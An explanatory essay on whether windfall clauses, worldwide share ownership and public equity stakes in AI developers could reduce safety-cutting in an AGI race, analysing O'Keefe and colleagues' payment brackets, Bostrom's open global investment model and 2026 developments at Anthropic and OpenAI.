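# Windfall clauses and broad ownership of AI companies: can sharing the money slow the race?

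## What could be shared, and why sharing might slow a race

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build the most capable AI first, and each has a reason to trade safety for speed. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, or superintelligence, which would do that work far better than people. Several proposals would spread the money from such a breakthrough beyond the company that achieves it. A developer could sign a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away a set fraction of its profits if they become enormous. Companies could let people in every country buy their shares. Governments could hold shares for their citizens in a public wealth fund.

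The usual argument for sharing is fairness. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear part of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness entitles her to part of the gains. Sharing might also change the competitors' incentives. If winning paid less, or losing paid more, they might take more care, which would lower the girl's risk even if she never received any money.

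### How a race eats into safety

Suppose two developers in different countries, Alder and Birch, are about equally far along. Each could spend six more months testing its newest system before building a stronger one. The managers of each company know that the delay would lower the risk of a disaster but might let the other company build a stronger system first. If both waited, neither would fall behind and everybody would be safer. But neither can be sure that the other is waiting, so both cut the testing short.

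How strongly this affects them depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. The runner-up in an ordinary market can still make a decent profit, but AGI may be different. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organization Forethought, describes a case it calls speculative but plausible, in which the first project to build superintelligence automates nearly the whole economy, disarms every other military power without bloodshed and stops anyone else from building a rival system. The prize may therefore include control, security and status as well as profit. If Alder's managers believe even a mild version of this, coming second will seem to them little better than getting nothing.

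Bostrom and colleagues expect developers in a race to spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays for installing and testing control methods, and avoid methods that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a frontrunner might need to pause at some critical level of capability while its safety team catches up, and that it has less room to do so when competitors are close behind. If Alder leads by two years, it can test for six months and stay ahead, but it probably can't if it leads by only six weeks.

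Racers still have reason to take some precautions, because the winner has to live in the world it wins, and skipping every safeguard would leave that world worthless. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the chapter on collaboration in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that many models of a race predict less safety than the racers would like, rather than none. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same guide, doubts that safety and capability are so separate, since customers may reward careful companies and AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. That seems right for faults that customers notice. It is less reassuring about faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough to do great harm, because developers would still be tempted to hurry despite them.

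### Money, control and values

If Alder wins, its owners could share the money, the control or the values, and they could share any one of these without sharing the others.

Sharing money means paying out part of the profits, or letting other people own part of the company and receive profits that way. Control is the power to decide what Alder builds, when it stops, and who may use its AI for what. An ordinary share carries both a claim on profit and a vote, but a company can separate them. Bostrom sketches classes of shares with the same right to profit but very different numbers of votes.

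This distinction mattered in a debate between American politicians and AI executives in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of companies such as OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but rejected 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public...* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). The figure mattered to Sanders because it would give the public power over decisions. *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (Axios, 2026) reported that people in the industry had floated stakes of 1 to 5%. A holder of 5% collects dividends but can lose every vote. So the two sides could agree that the public should own part of the AI companies but disagree about whether it should have any say in running them.

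Values, meaning whose ideals and instructions Alder's engineers build the AI to follow, are also a separate matter. Alder could give half its profits to humanity and still train its AI to favor one country's interests or its founders' idea of a good life, or it could keep every dollar and build an AI that respects what most people care about. The people at Birch may care more about this than about any payout. If they expect Alder's AI to reshape the world according to values they detest, a generous payout gives them little reason to slow down.

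Bostrom's 2014 book joined the two concerns in its common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The proposals to share profits address the benefit but leave open which ideals superintelligence should serve.

### Two ways for money to narrow the gap

If two companies race for a prize worth 100 units, and the winner's owners keep all of it while the loser's owners get nothing, the gap between winning and losing is 100 units. Sharing can narrow that gap by reducing what the winner keeps or by raising what the loser gets.

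A pledge to the public narrows the gap between winning and losing mainly by reducing what the winner keeps. If Alder and Birch each promise humanity half of a prize of 100, the winner's owners keep 50. The other 50 is split among some eight billion people, so the amount that reaches the losing company's few thousand owners is negligible. The loser's share is larger if Birch loses and is a national project whose leaders count their citizens' gains as their own. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a country of that size would collect about 2 of the 50.

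O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) had this international reach in mind when they wrote in *The Windfall Clause* that the clause could reduce adversarial competition between countries for the benefits of AI. They were replying to critics who would simply tax the profits. Their four motives for the clause are to address job losses, reduce inequality, support social stability and strengthen norms of developing AI for good. A slower race would be a welcome side effect, but they don't argue in detail that the clause would cause one. A national wealth fund offers a foreign rival even less, because it pays only its own country's citizens.

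Owning shares in a rival raises the payoff from losing. If the owners of Alder and Birch each hold 20% of the other company, the winner's owners keep 80% of the prize and the loser's owners get 20%.

| Arrangement | Winner's owners get | Loser's owners get | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both pledge half to the public | 50 | almost 0 | about 50 |
| Each side owns 20% of the other | 80 | 20 | 60 |

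Judged by the gap alone, the pledge does slightly better. But when Alder is ahead, the pledge leaves Birch's owners with almost no money at stake in Alder's project. They want to survive, like everyone else, but as investors they lose no more if Alder's AI ends in disaster than if it succeeds. With shares, they have 20 at stake in Alder finishing safely, so pressing Alder to hurry would endanger their own money. Shares also don't depend on generosity, because Birch's owners buy their stake in Alder, much as they would buy insurance against losing.

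The gap doesn't determine how careful the racers will be either, because a smaller prize gives the winner less reason to hurry but also less to lose if hurrying ends badly.

A loser might need very little if the prize is vast. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the world economy grows 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings. At that size, 5% of world output would give every person alive $40,000 a year. At that scale, even the 2 units that reach Birch's citizens through a public pledge might buy nearly everything they want to buy. The argument holds for wants that a finite amount of wealth can satisfy, such as health, comfort and a long life, which Bostrom calls resource-satiable. It fails for the wish to be ahead of Alder, because no payout can put both Alder and Birch in front. Bostrom grants that many of the people and governments involved have such wishes.

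### Why the promise has to come early

While Alder and Birch are equally likely to win a prize of 100, an agreement to split it evenly gives each company's owners a certain 50 instead of a 50% chance of 100. Most owners would accept, because the first 50 would change their lives more than the second. But if Alder pulls ahead until its chance of winning is 90%, its owners would be trading an average of 90 for 50, and they would have good reason to refuse.

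Bostrom and colleagues make the general case for sharing with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what place they will have in society. The builders of advanced AI are in a similar position as long as nobody can tell when or where it will arrive, or who will make it. They should therefore welcome an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains. The same reasoning applies to power. The three authors suggest that most people would rather be certain of running their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of running ten people's lives and a nine-in-ten chance of running none.

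A pledge to the public is cheap early on because the company will probably never have to pay. Bostrom's 2014 book gave the example of a firm that distributes profits to its shareholders in the ordinary way up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and sends everything above the ceiling to all of humanity. Since any given firm was extremely unlikely to earn that much, adopting the rule would have cost it practically nothing.

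Agreeing early also has drawbacks. *Superintelligence 28* notes that collaboration is hard to start while few people think the project is important. A promise that costs nothing to make is also poor evidence that the signer intends to keep it. Payment comes due only once the signer is rich, and by then the signer may be powerful enough to resist paying.

It is easier to guess who would earn a windfall now than it was in 2014, when none of the private developers that Bostrom lists in 2025 (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI) existed. A founder could then have signed away a trillion-dollar windfall as a gesture, but investors who can name the likely winners have to treat the same commitment as a real reduction in the value of their shares.

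### From a principle to a bill in Congress

The common good principle of 2014 was a moral norm that Bostrom hoped people would adopt before anyone had much to lose by it. O'Keefe and colleagues then developed one of its illustrations into the windfall clause, a legal commitment for companies. Lucas Perry traced the clause back to the principle when he interviewed Cullen O'Keefe for the Future of Life Institute. In 2025 Bostrom proposed open global investment (OGI), a model in which companies build AGI under government rules while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The idea entered American politics in 2026. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and on June 2 Sanders announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI firms into such a fund (Fortune, 2026).

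Four views have come out of this history. The first is that a pledge of extreme profits is the best place to start, because a company can sign it without waiting for a government and commit some of the winnings while they are still hypothetical. Supporters of open investment would rather give rivals a stake. Bostrom says shares in an American AGI company might reduce the urgency or scale of rivals' projects "at the margins", but would not at present make America's rivals abandon them. He also says the proposal does not rest on a very high level of conviction. Others want governments to hold the shares, chiefly so that citizens get a return and, in Sanders's version, a say; any effect on the race is secondary. Skeptics of all three approaches think that Alder and Birch are racing for control and security, and that no division of the money will slow them much.

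Much of the disagreement is about what the leaders of Alder and Birch want, and how much of it money can buy. Even if they care about money, it is unclear whether a smaller prize would make them more careful, or whether a stake in Alder would persuade Birch to slow down. Every sharing scheme also depends on somebody keeping their word when breaking it would be most profitable. Alder's managers would have to pay what they pledged when the windfall arrives, and Alder's government would have to let foreigners keep a large part of the most valuable company on Earth.

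## The proposal that developers pledge extreme profits in advance

A windfall clause would base what a company owed on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues set out the full design in 2020 at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. They count profits as a windfall from about 1% of gross world product, and they could find no company in history that had earned that much. They wrote that they were not very confident companies ought to adopt the clause.

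### Why a company might sign

The clause is mainly meant to help the public. Its payments would be a kind of insurance for people who lose their jobs to automation. An early agreement would also let people calmly debate how to divide the gains, before some are far richer and the rest are resentful.

Signing is voluntary, though, so O'Keefe and colleagues also give reasons why it could benefit the company. Customers may think better of it. Researchers may prefer to work there, perhaps for less money. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than those with a poor one. Politicians may also be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that has already promised the public a share.

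The last of these has an odd precedent. The Belgian mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga earned so much from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political danger. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

A company that signs a windfall clause gains goodwill immediately but pays decades later, if ever. This makes it easier to persuade companies to sign, but it also affects which ones do. Managers answer to shareholders, so they should be more willing to pledge a windfall the less they expect one, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. If Alder is confident of winning the race and Birch is not, Birch will sign first, but its pledge does little to reduce the prize because it will probably lose.

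### What a signer would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues set six requirements for the payment formula. Outsiders must be able to easily check what a signer owes (transparency). The amount must depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity), because a trillion dollars would be a less remarkable profit in an economy ten times larger. The amount must also be big enough to help with the problems that motivate the clause (adequacy). A signer should start paying small sums before it earns a windfall (pre-windfall commitment), partly for practice and partly because a company that has paid for years can't easily claim that it never meant to be bound. A signer should always keep more money when it earns more (incentive alignment), so that it has no reason to hold its profits down. It must still be able to compete with companies that have not signed (competitiveness).

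The formula they offer as an illustration works like income tax brackets:

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the signer owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the proposal's example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first band, which ends at $268 billion. The second band covers the next $2.412 trillion, up to $2.68 trillion, and 1% of that is $24.12 billion. The third band covers the remaining $2.32 trillion, and 20% of that is $464 billion. The company owes $488.12 billion in total.

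That is a huge donation, but it is only 9.8% of the profit. When Alder and Birch each pledged half the prize, the gap between winning and losing fell by about half. At these rates, a $5 trillion profit would leave the gap only about a tenth smaller. Even a company that earned the entire output of the world would owe only about 47%. O'Keefe and colleagues were designing a source of money for the public, and low rates suit that purpose because they keep signers competitive, but they would do little to slow a race.

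### The brackets at today's profits

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. A signer would therefore start paying this year once its profit reached about $126 billion. The 20% rate would begin at $1.26 trillion and the 50% rate at $12.6 trillion.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, only the state oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% in 2018. Four technology companies have since passed that threshold, which was $118 billion for 2025. Their annual accounts show that Apple earned about $133 billion before tax and Microsoft about $124 billion in financial years ending in 2025. After tax, Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia earned about $120 billion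 in the year to January 2026. None of them would owe much. Apple would owe 1% of its profit above the threshold, or roughly $145 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known companies trying to build AGI, would owe nothing. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Even if all of that were profit, a full year at the same pace would bring in about $33 billion, a quarter of the amount at which payments start. Anthropic is growing fast enough to reach that amount in a few years, since its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.2 billion. OpenAI has no profit because it still spends more than it earns.

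A trigger based on total profit therefore applies to Apple's income from phones before it applies to either AI company. This does little harm at a rate of 1%, and the small early payments are intentional. The accounting is a worse problem. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion but reported a loss of about $80 billion, because its rising share price forced it to revalue notes that convert into stock (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Under a clause that counts income before tax, this rise in value would have moved Anthropic further from the trigger.

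O'Keefe and colleagues thought market value might be a better trigger than profit, partly because managers can't push it down without upsetting shareholders. A company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, but it could pay in new shares, another variation they consider.

The amount owed also depends on how many companies earn the profits. If ten companies each earned 0.9% of gross world product, they would together owe about $100 billion at the 2026 level of output. A single company with the same combined profit would owe about $2 trillion. The public would therefore benefit much from this clause only if one company earned far more than the rest.

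### What the promise costs on the day of signing

The clause is supposed to be cheap to sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues put a number on how cheap. They take a company in 2019 that has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and will then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Money due in the future is worth less than money today, so they shrink each payment by 10% for every year of waiting. The first payment is 41 years away, and the sum of them all is

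$488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = $64.9 billion.

A pledge with a 1% chance of requiring a $64.9 billion payment has an expected cost of about $649 million. This one-time cost is about 60% more than the $414 million that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

The calculation has a small flaw. It discounts at 10% by multiplying by 0.9 for each year, but the usual method is to divide by 1.1, which raises the answer to about $1.08 billion. A large company could still afford that. The result depends much more on the long wait before any payment and the small chance of having to make one than on this correction.

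Suppose a company signs today with a 10% chance of the same windfall, and the first payment is ten years away. The higher chance multiplies the cost of the pledge by ten, and cutting 31 years from the wait multiplies it by about another nineteen, so the cost rises from $1.08 billion to about $207 billion. Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. A pledge on these terms would take more than a tenth of that value from its shareholders. Nobody knows whether 10% and ten years are the right numbers for any company, but a board that used them would have to treat the pledge as a major expense.

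### Whether directors may sign away profits

Shareholders might sue directors for promising so much of the company's future income to outsiders. O'Keefe and colleagues examine this risk mainly under the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and under the business judgment rule its courts generally let a decision stand if the directors made it with care and without a personal interest, even when the benefit to the company is vague.

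A gift must also be reasonable in size. Courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a case about donations to a museum, one estimate put the gift at 7% of the company's net income and another at 15 to 17%. The court found the gift reasonable without deciding which estimate was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a company's charitable gift.

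A company in the top bracket could owe far more than 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options. They give the example of Facebook, which in 2005 granted Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. Earlier that year, the company had been valued at $100 million. He used the options in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth little when Facebook granted them, though the eventual gain would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company.

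This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because it depends on the windfall being remote. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that signing the clause could itself breach the directors' duties if "windfall profits were imminent". The same problem arises with stock options. In a 2007 case about Tyson Foods, a Delaware court refused to dismiss a claim that directors had breached their duties by granting options shortly before they released good news they already knew about. A board that signed a windfall clause while its engineers were months from a breakthrough might face a similar complaint.

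Anthropic's share price doesn't show how close a windfall is. Investors who want a 10% annual return on $1.5 trillion need average profits of around $150 billion a year. Either a near-certain $150 billion or a 3% chance of $5 trillion would provide that average. In both cases, a director could hardly argue in court that the chance of large profits is negligible.

A clause signed today would probably survive in court anyway, at least at moderate levels of profit. Under the brackets above, the payment stays below 10% of profit until profit passes about 1.9% of gross world product, or $2.4 trillion at 2026 output. Up to that point, a judge who ignored the odds of a windfall and looked only at the final payment could still call it reasonable. Much higher rates would be harder to defend, but a pledge would need them to take away a large part of the winner's prize.

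Anthropic's directors could defend a gift to humanity more easily than the directors of an ordinary company could, because of Anthropic's legal form and stated purpose. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a social good as well as profit, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips explain in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). It is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Its chartered purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted by Lévesque in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026).

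Directors can also lower the legal risk by signing the pledge early and asking shareholders to approve it first. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, shareholders have about three years from the signing to sue, because Delaware courts do not treat each payment under an old contract as a new wrong. If the windfall arrived in the fourth year, a challenge would probably be too late. Shareholders who voted for the pledge, or who bought their shares knowing about it, also have weaker grounds to challenge it.

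Chinese law may be even more favorable to a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues, who say they are not experts in it, note that China's company law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", although nobody can enforce that provision.

### Who would hand out the money

The company would pay a distributor, a separate body that is the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors to do as much good as possible with each dollar, resist pressure from powerful people and governments, and give the public some voice. They also want companies to get enough credit to stay willing to take part. They sketch three bodies that might meet these goals.

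A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to give grants to the most effective projects. Its managers would come from different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own. Its charter would give an outside party the right to sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose. A Windfall Trust would instead make every living person an equal beneficiary, and would pay out the money or invest it for later generations. There could be several such trusts in different countries, so that if a government seized one, payments could go to another. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI on problems such as disease and poor infrastructure.

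If ten billion people shared the $488 billion from the example equally, each would receive only about $49 a year. Health programs might achieve more with the same money. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than giving people cash. But the most effective projects are mostly in the poorest countries, and citizens elsewhere might object to receiving nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that every country could get a fixed amount, perhaps in proportion to its population.

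A rival government would presumably consider its share of the money before deciding whether it could accept losing the race. A country with a sixth of the world's people would collect about $81 billion a year, while the winning company kept $4.5 trillion before tax. The country would also have no say over the AI, because O'Keefe and colleagues leave control with the company. Even if the company paid in shares, they would carry no votes.

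### Why not simply tax the windfall?

One objection to the clause is that a government could raise the same money through a tax, without the company's consent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this objection. They agree that elected legislatures have more legitimacy than a private contract, and that states are better at making companies pay. The clause would not prevent governments from taxing a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues would even let a fair global tax replace it, with an independent body judging whether a particular tax was good enough.

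They reply that no such tax is in sight. A pledge requires one company's consent, while a tax requires a political majority, and a global tax requires one in many countries. Waiting until the windfall arrives is risky because the winner could spend a small part of it on lobbying against the tax. A national tax would also mainly help the citizens of the country that collects it, probably a rich one, whereas a distributor could send the money anywhere.

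Events in 2026 support the point about majorities. Sanders's plan to put half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund needs approval from Congress, but Anthropic needed only its own stockholders' approval to set aside 5% of its shares.

A tax has one advantage over a clause in a race. It applies to every company in the country, so it would not give investors a reason to favor one over another. If Alder signs a clause and Birch does not, investors can expect a higher return from Birch and may move their money there, making the more public-spirited company less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and say the clause may not be worth pursuing if nobody can fix it. They suggest that signers could pay in shares that rank behind those of new investors. New investors would then lose little, but existing owners would bear more of the cost and the public's claim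 would rank lower.

A tax stops working this way when Alder and Birch are in different countries. Neither government would want to handicap its own company, and neither would get anything from the other's tax. A pledge would at least send some money across the border if both companies signed.

### What developers have promised instead

No AI developer has announced signing a windfall clause. OpenAI's former cap on its investors' returns was similar in form. The closest arrangement now is the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October 2026. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026).

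Some of this resembles variations that O'Keefe and colleagues considered in 2020. The fund holds shares instead of waiting for profits, and its stake can grow with the company's value. If each step requires a 50% rise in value over the one before, a tenfold increase would bring the total to 15%, as long as the board approved every addition. That is a larger fraction than a $5 trillion winner would owe under the illustrative brackets. Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the fund. Canelakes valued those shares at about $74 billion in late November.

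But Anthropic owns the fund, so its promise is in effect to itself. A windfall clause would give an outside distributor a legal right to the money. Anthropic has announced no timetable for payments. Because the fund is a limited liability company, it is exempt from the rule that foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year, and it can disclose less. The structure also allows payments to individuals, which an ordinary charity could not make, and Anthropic has mentioned payments to "specific populations" as a possibility. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips in October that the announcement was more an intention for the future than "an act now".

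Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares. Canelakes reports that the pledged shares were worth about $112 billion at the public offering price, but the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Many employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give.

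Taken at face value, the founders' promise cuts their personal gains far more than a windfall clause would, but it may do little to slow them down. People who give their money away but choose where it goes can care about making it almost as much as if they meant to spend it on themselves, because a larger fortune lets them do more for the causes they favor. The pledges also do nothing to reduce the founders' control of the company. They would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how to cast those votes. Their control is not complete, because a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board.

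The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* proposed that if a company ever paid under such a pledge, the money would go to a fund in which every person on Earth held a share. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and build toward a minimum income for all. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

The Windfall Trust now works mainly on policy. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. Its first large product is a guide to possible responses, which the trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents as a starting point for policymakers. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, still argues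 for a global dividend that would share concentrated AI wealth. No developer is bound by a windfall clause, so such a dividend would need another source of money.

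## The proposal that anyone in the world may own shares

Bostrom's open global investment model (OGI) is based on the idea that shares can spread AI profits without a pledge. He calls it "basically the status quo", or more precisely an ideal that today's arrangements only approximate. He published the model in July 2025 and revised it that August.

### How the model works

OGI has five elements:

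1. Companies that build AGI encourage people around the world to buy their shares.
2. Companies and governments reduce the risk that anyone will seize the business or its profits.
3. The companies strengthen their own oversight, for instance with a board that meets more often and has more means of checking on managers.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible AI development, or forms a partnership with the companies.
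5. Governments add international agreements, as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Under the fourth element, the host government keeps a lot of power. It could stop a company from selling an unsafe product, or halt work on stronger systems until they met safety standards. A risky project would therefore need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a project in a government laboratory would need only the government's. If AI advanced very quickly, ordinary rule-making would be too slow, and Bostrom suggests that officials might have to work inside the company.

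The model has two versions, one with a single leading company (OGI-1) and one with several (OGI-N). In OGI-1, governments would help one company get far ahead, perhaps by giving it subsidies and tax breaks, keeping advanced chips from its competitors, and letting it buy those competitors despite the usual rules against monopoly. In OGI-N, governments would do none of this, and the result would be close to the present situation. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two.

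For a race, the choice between one company and several may matter more than who owns the shares. If Alder bought every other American developer, the race at home would end, and its managers could pause for six months without losing to an American competitor, whoever its shareholders were. Alder would still be racing Birch abroad, and its own government would now be pushing it to win. With several companies, the race at home would continue. Bostrom concedes that a company that held back a harmful product might lose the sale to a less careful one.

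### Profit and votes

Bostrom gives the example of three classes of shares with the same right to profit. A Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Class B and C shares might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a common framework for responsible AI, and founders or other key parties might receive some of the Class C shares. He says that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread.

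Suppose Alder issues 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B shares and 10 Class C shares. The three classes carry 900, 900 and 10,000 votes respectively, so the owners of Class C collect 1% of the profit and cast about 85% of the votes. Bostrom suggests a possible ceiling on how much any one country could own, such as 20%. If Birch's government bought 200 Class A shares, it would reach that ceiling and collect 20% of Alder's profit but cast only 1.7% of the votes.

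The United States could also use the extra votes to bargain, by offering Class C shares to countries that helped it restrict chip exports or accepted its safety rules. This might do more for safety than dividends would, because buyers would have to accept limits on their own AI projects in return. But a country targeted by the export restrictions would be unlikely to qualify, so the rival that most needed reassurance would get a share of the profit but almost no say in the company.

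It would also have to pay. At Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion, a 20% stake would cost $300 billion.

### Why Bostrom favors it

One of Bostrom's three reasons for the model is that property law already exists, and courts, companies and investors have long relied on it. He thinks it may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented specially for AGI.

Another argument is that wide ownership would give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. Politicians and rich investors with money in Alder, both at home and abroad, would lose money if the company were seized. Foreign rivals could also take part in the project instead of watching it with resentment.

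Bostrom's remaining reason is that OGI could start soon. The people who run and own AI companies would probably accept it, and it needs neither a treaty nor huge sums from taxpayers. He contrasts it with a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which the American government would run, and with a project like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. *open global investment comparisons and critique*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OGI would take months to set up and that either alternative would take years.

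Two leading AI developers went public in 2026 without any new law or treaty, which supports the point about feasibility. But wide ownership among the elite could protect a company from careful politicians as well as reckless ones. An investor who would lose money if the government seized Alder would also lose money if the government made Alder pause for a year. A commenter on Bostrom's paper called this a "huge moral hazard" for anyone who invests in a leading AI company, since supporting stricter regulation would then cost them a fortune.

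### What the model would do to the race

Bostrom claims only that the chance to invest "might, at the margin, reduce" the "urgency or scale" of rivals' AGI projects. He is comparing OGI with a national project or a privately held company, either of which would leave rivals with even less to gain from an American success.

Bostrom is cautious because a shareholder might not be able to use the AI. The American government could forbid Alder to sell its best systems abroad on the grounds that they were useful in war. Birch's government would then collect dividends while its army and industry fell behind. Bostrom accepts that rival states might build their own AGI even if they owned large stakes in the American companies and trusted the United States to respect their property.

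He describes two situations in which a rival might still step back. In one, it has become overwhelmingly clear that racing carries an extreme risk of human extinction. In the other, the American company is so far ahead that competing is obviously futile. In either case, the danger or the futility would be the rival's main reason to stop. Owning shares would make stopping less painful, which could matter to a government that was nearly persuaded.

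Selling shares could even speed the race up, because a company that issues new shares can spend the buyers' money on chips. Anthropic took in about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering in November and another $26 billion from a private sale to chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). It has committed to spend at least $231 billion on computing from Google and Amazon over the next decade, according to prospectus figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Another commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested that countries buy only existing shares from other investors, so that the company would get no new money. That would help, though heavy buying could push up the share price and let the company raise money more cheaply later.

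Protection against seizure creates a further problem because it makes winning more attractive. If Alder's owners think there is a 30% chance that their government will take everything after they win, a prize of 100 is worth only 70 to them on average. A reliable guarantee raises that to 100. Suppose the owners of Alder and Birch also each hold 20% of the other company, as in the earlier example. Under the guarantee, this narrows the gap between winning and losing from 100 to 60. But the gap was only 70 before the guarantee, so the whole arrangement narrows it by 10 rather than 40.

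### Whether it is fairer than a national project

Bostrom's case for OGI rests more on fairness than on racing. He points out that a project owned by the American government would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares such a project with OGI using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

Statisticians calculate it by lining people up from poorest to richest and drawing a curve of how much the poorest 10% own, the poorest 20%, and so on. If B is the area under that curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. For a project that all Americans own equally, the curve stays at zero for the 95.8% of people who own nothing. It then climbs in a straight line to 1 over the remaining 4.2%. The area underneath is a triangle, so

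B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, and the Gini coefficient = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958.

Bostrom rounds this to 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92, which would make OGI the less unequal arrangement. The difference is bigger than it looks, because a coefficient of 0.91 corresponds to 9% of people owning everything in equal parts, more than twice the 4.2% who are American.

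The American figure is correct, but the figure for stocks is a guess. Bostrom starts from the coefficient for all wealth, 0.889, and raises it slightly because stocks are more concentrated than other property. In the United States, the richest 1% own about 35% of the wealth and 54% of publicly traded stock.

By his own numbers, he should probably have raised it further. The richest 1% of the world's people own almost half its wealth. If the American ratio between stocks and wealth holds worldwide, they own nearly three quarters of the stocks. If the remaining stocks are divided among the other 99% as unequally as the remaining wealth, the coefficient for the whole world is about 0.94. But most of those people own no stocks, so the division among them is probably more unequal than that. If the coefficient within the 99% is 0.9, the figure for the world is 0.96, and OGI has no advantage left.

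This is rough, and Bostrom has other points in his favor. He assumes that a national project would give every American an equal stake, which is generous to that alternative. Governments would also tax the companies and their shareholders and spend some of the money on people who own no shares. Competition between several companies would pass part of the gains to customers. But he acknowledges that the tax on a company's profits goes mainly to its home country, which under OGI would probably still be the United States.

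The comparison also leaves out who the owners are. People without shares get nothing directly under either arrangement, and a lower coefficient doesn't make them better off. A coefficient for all the world's stocks also doesn't describe an AI company in which founders, employees and early backers hold large stakes. It is even less informative about a race, because it would be the same if every shareholder lived in the United States or Europe, and the government behind Birch would want to know how much of Alder its own people owned.

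### Who owns the leading companies now

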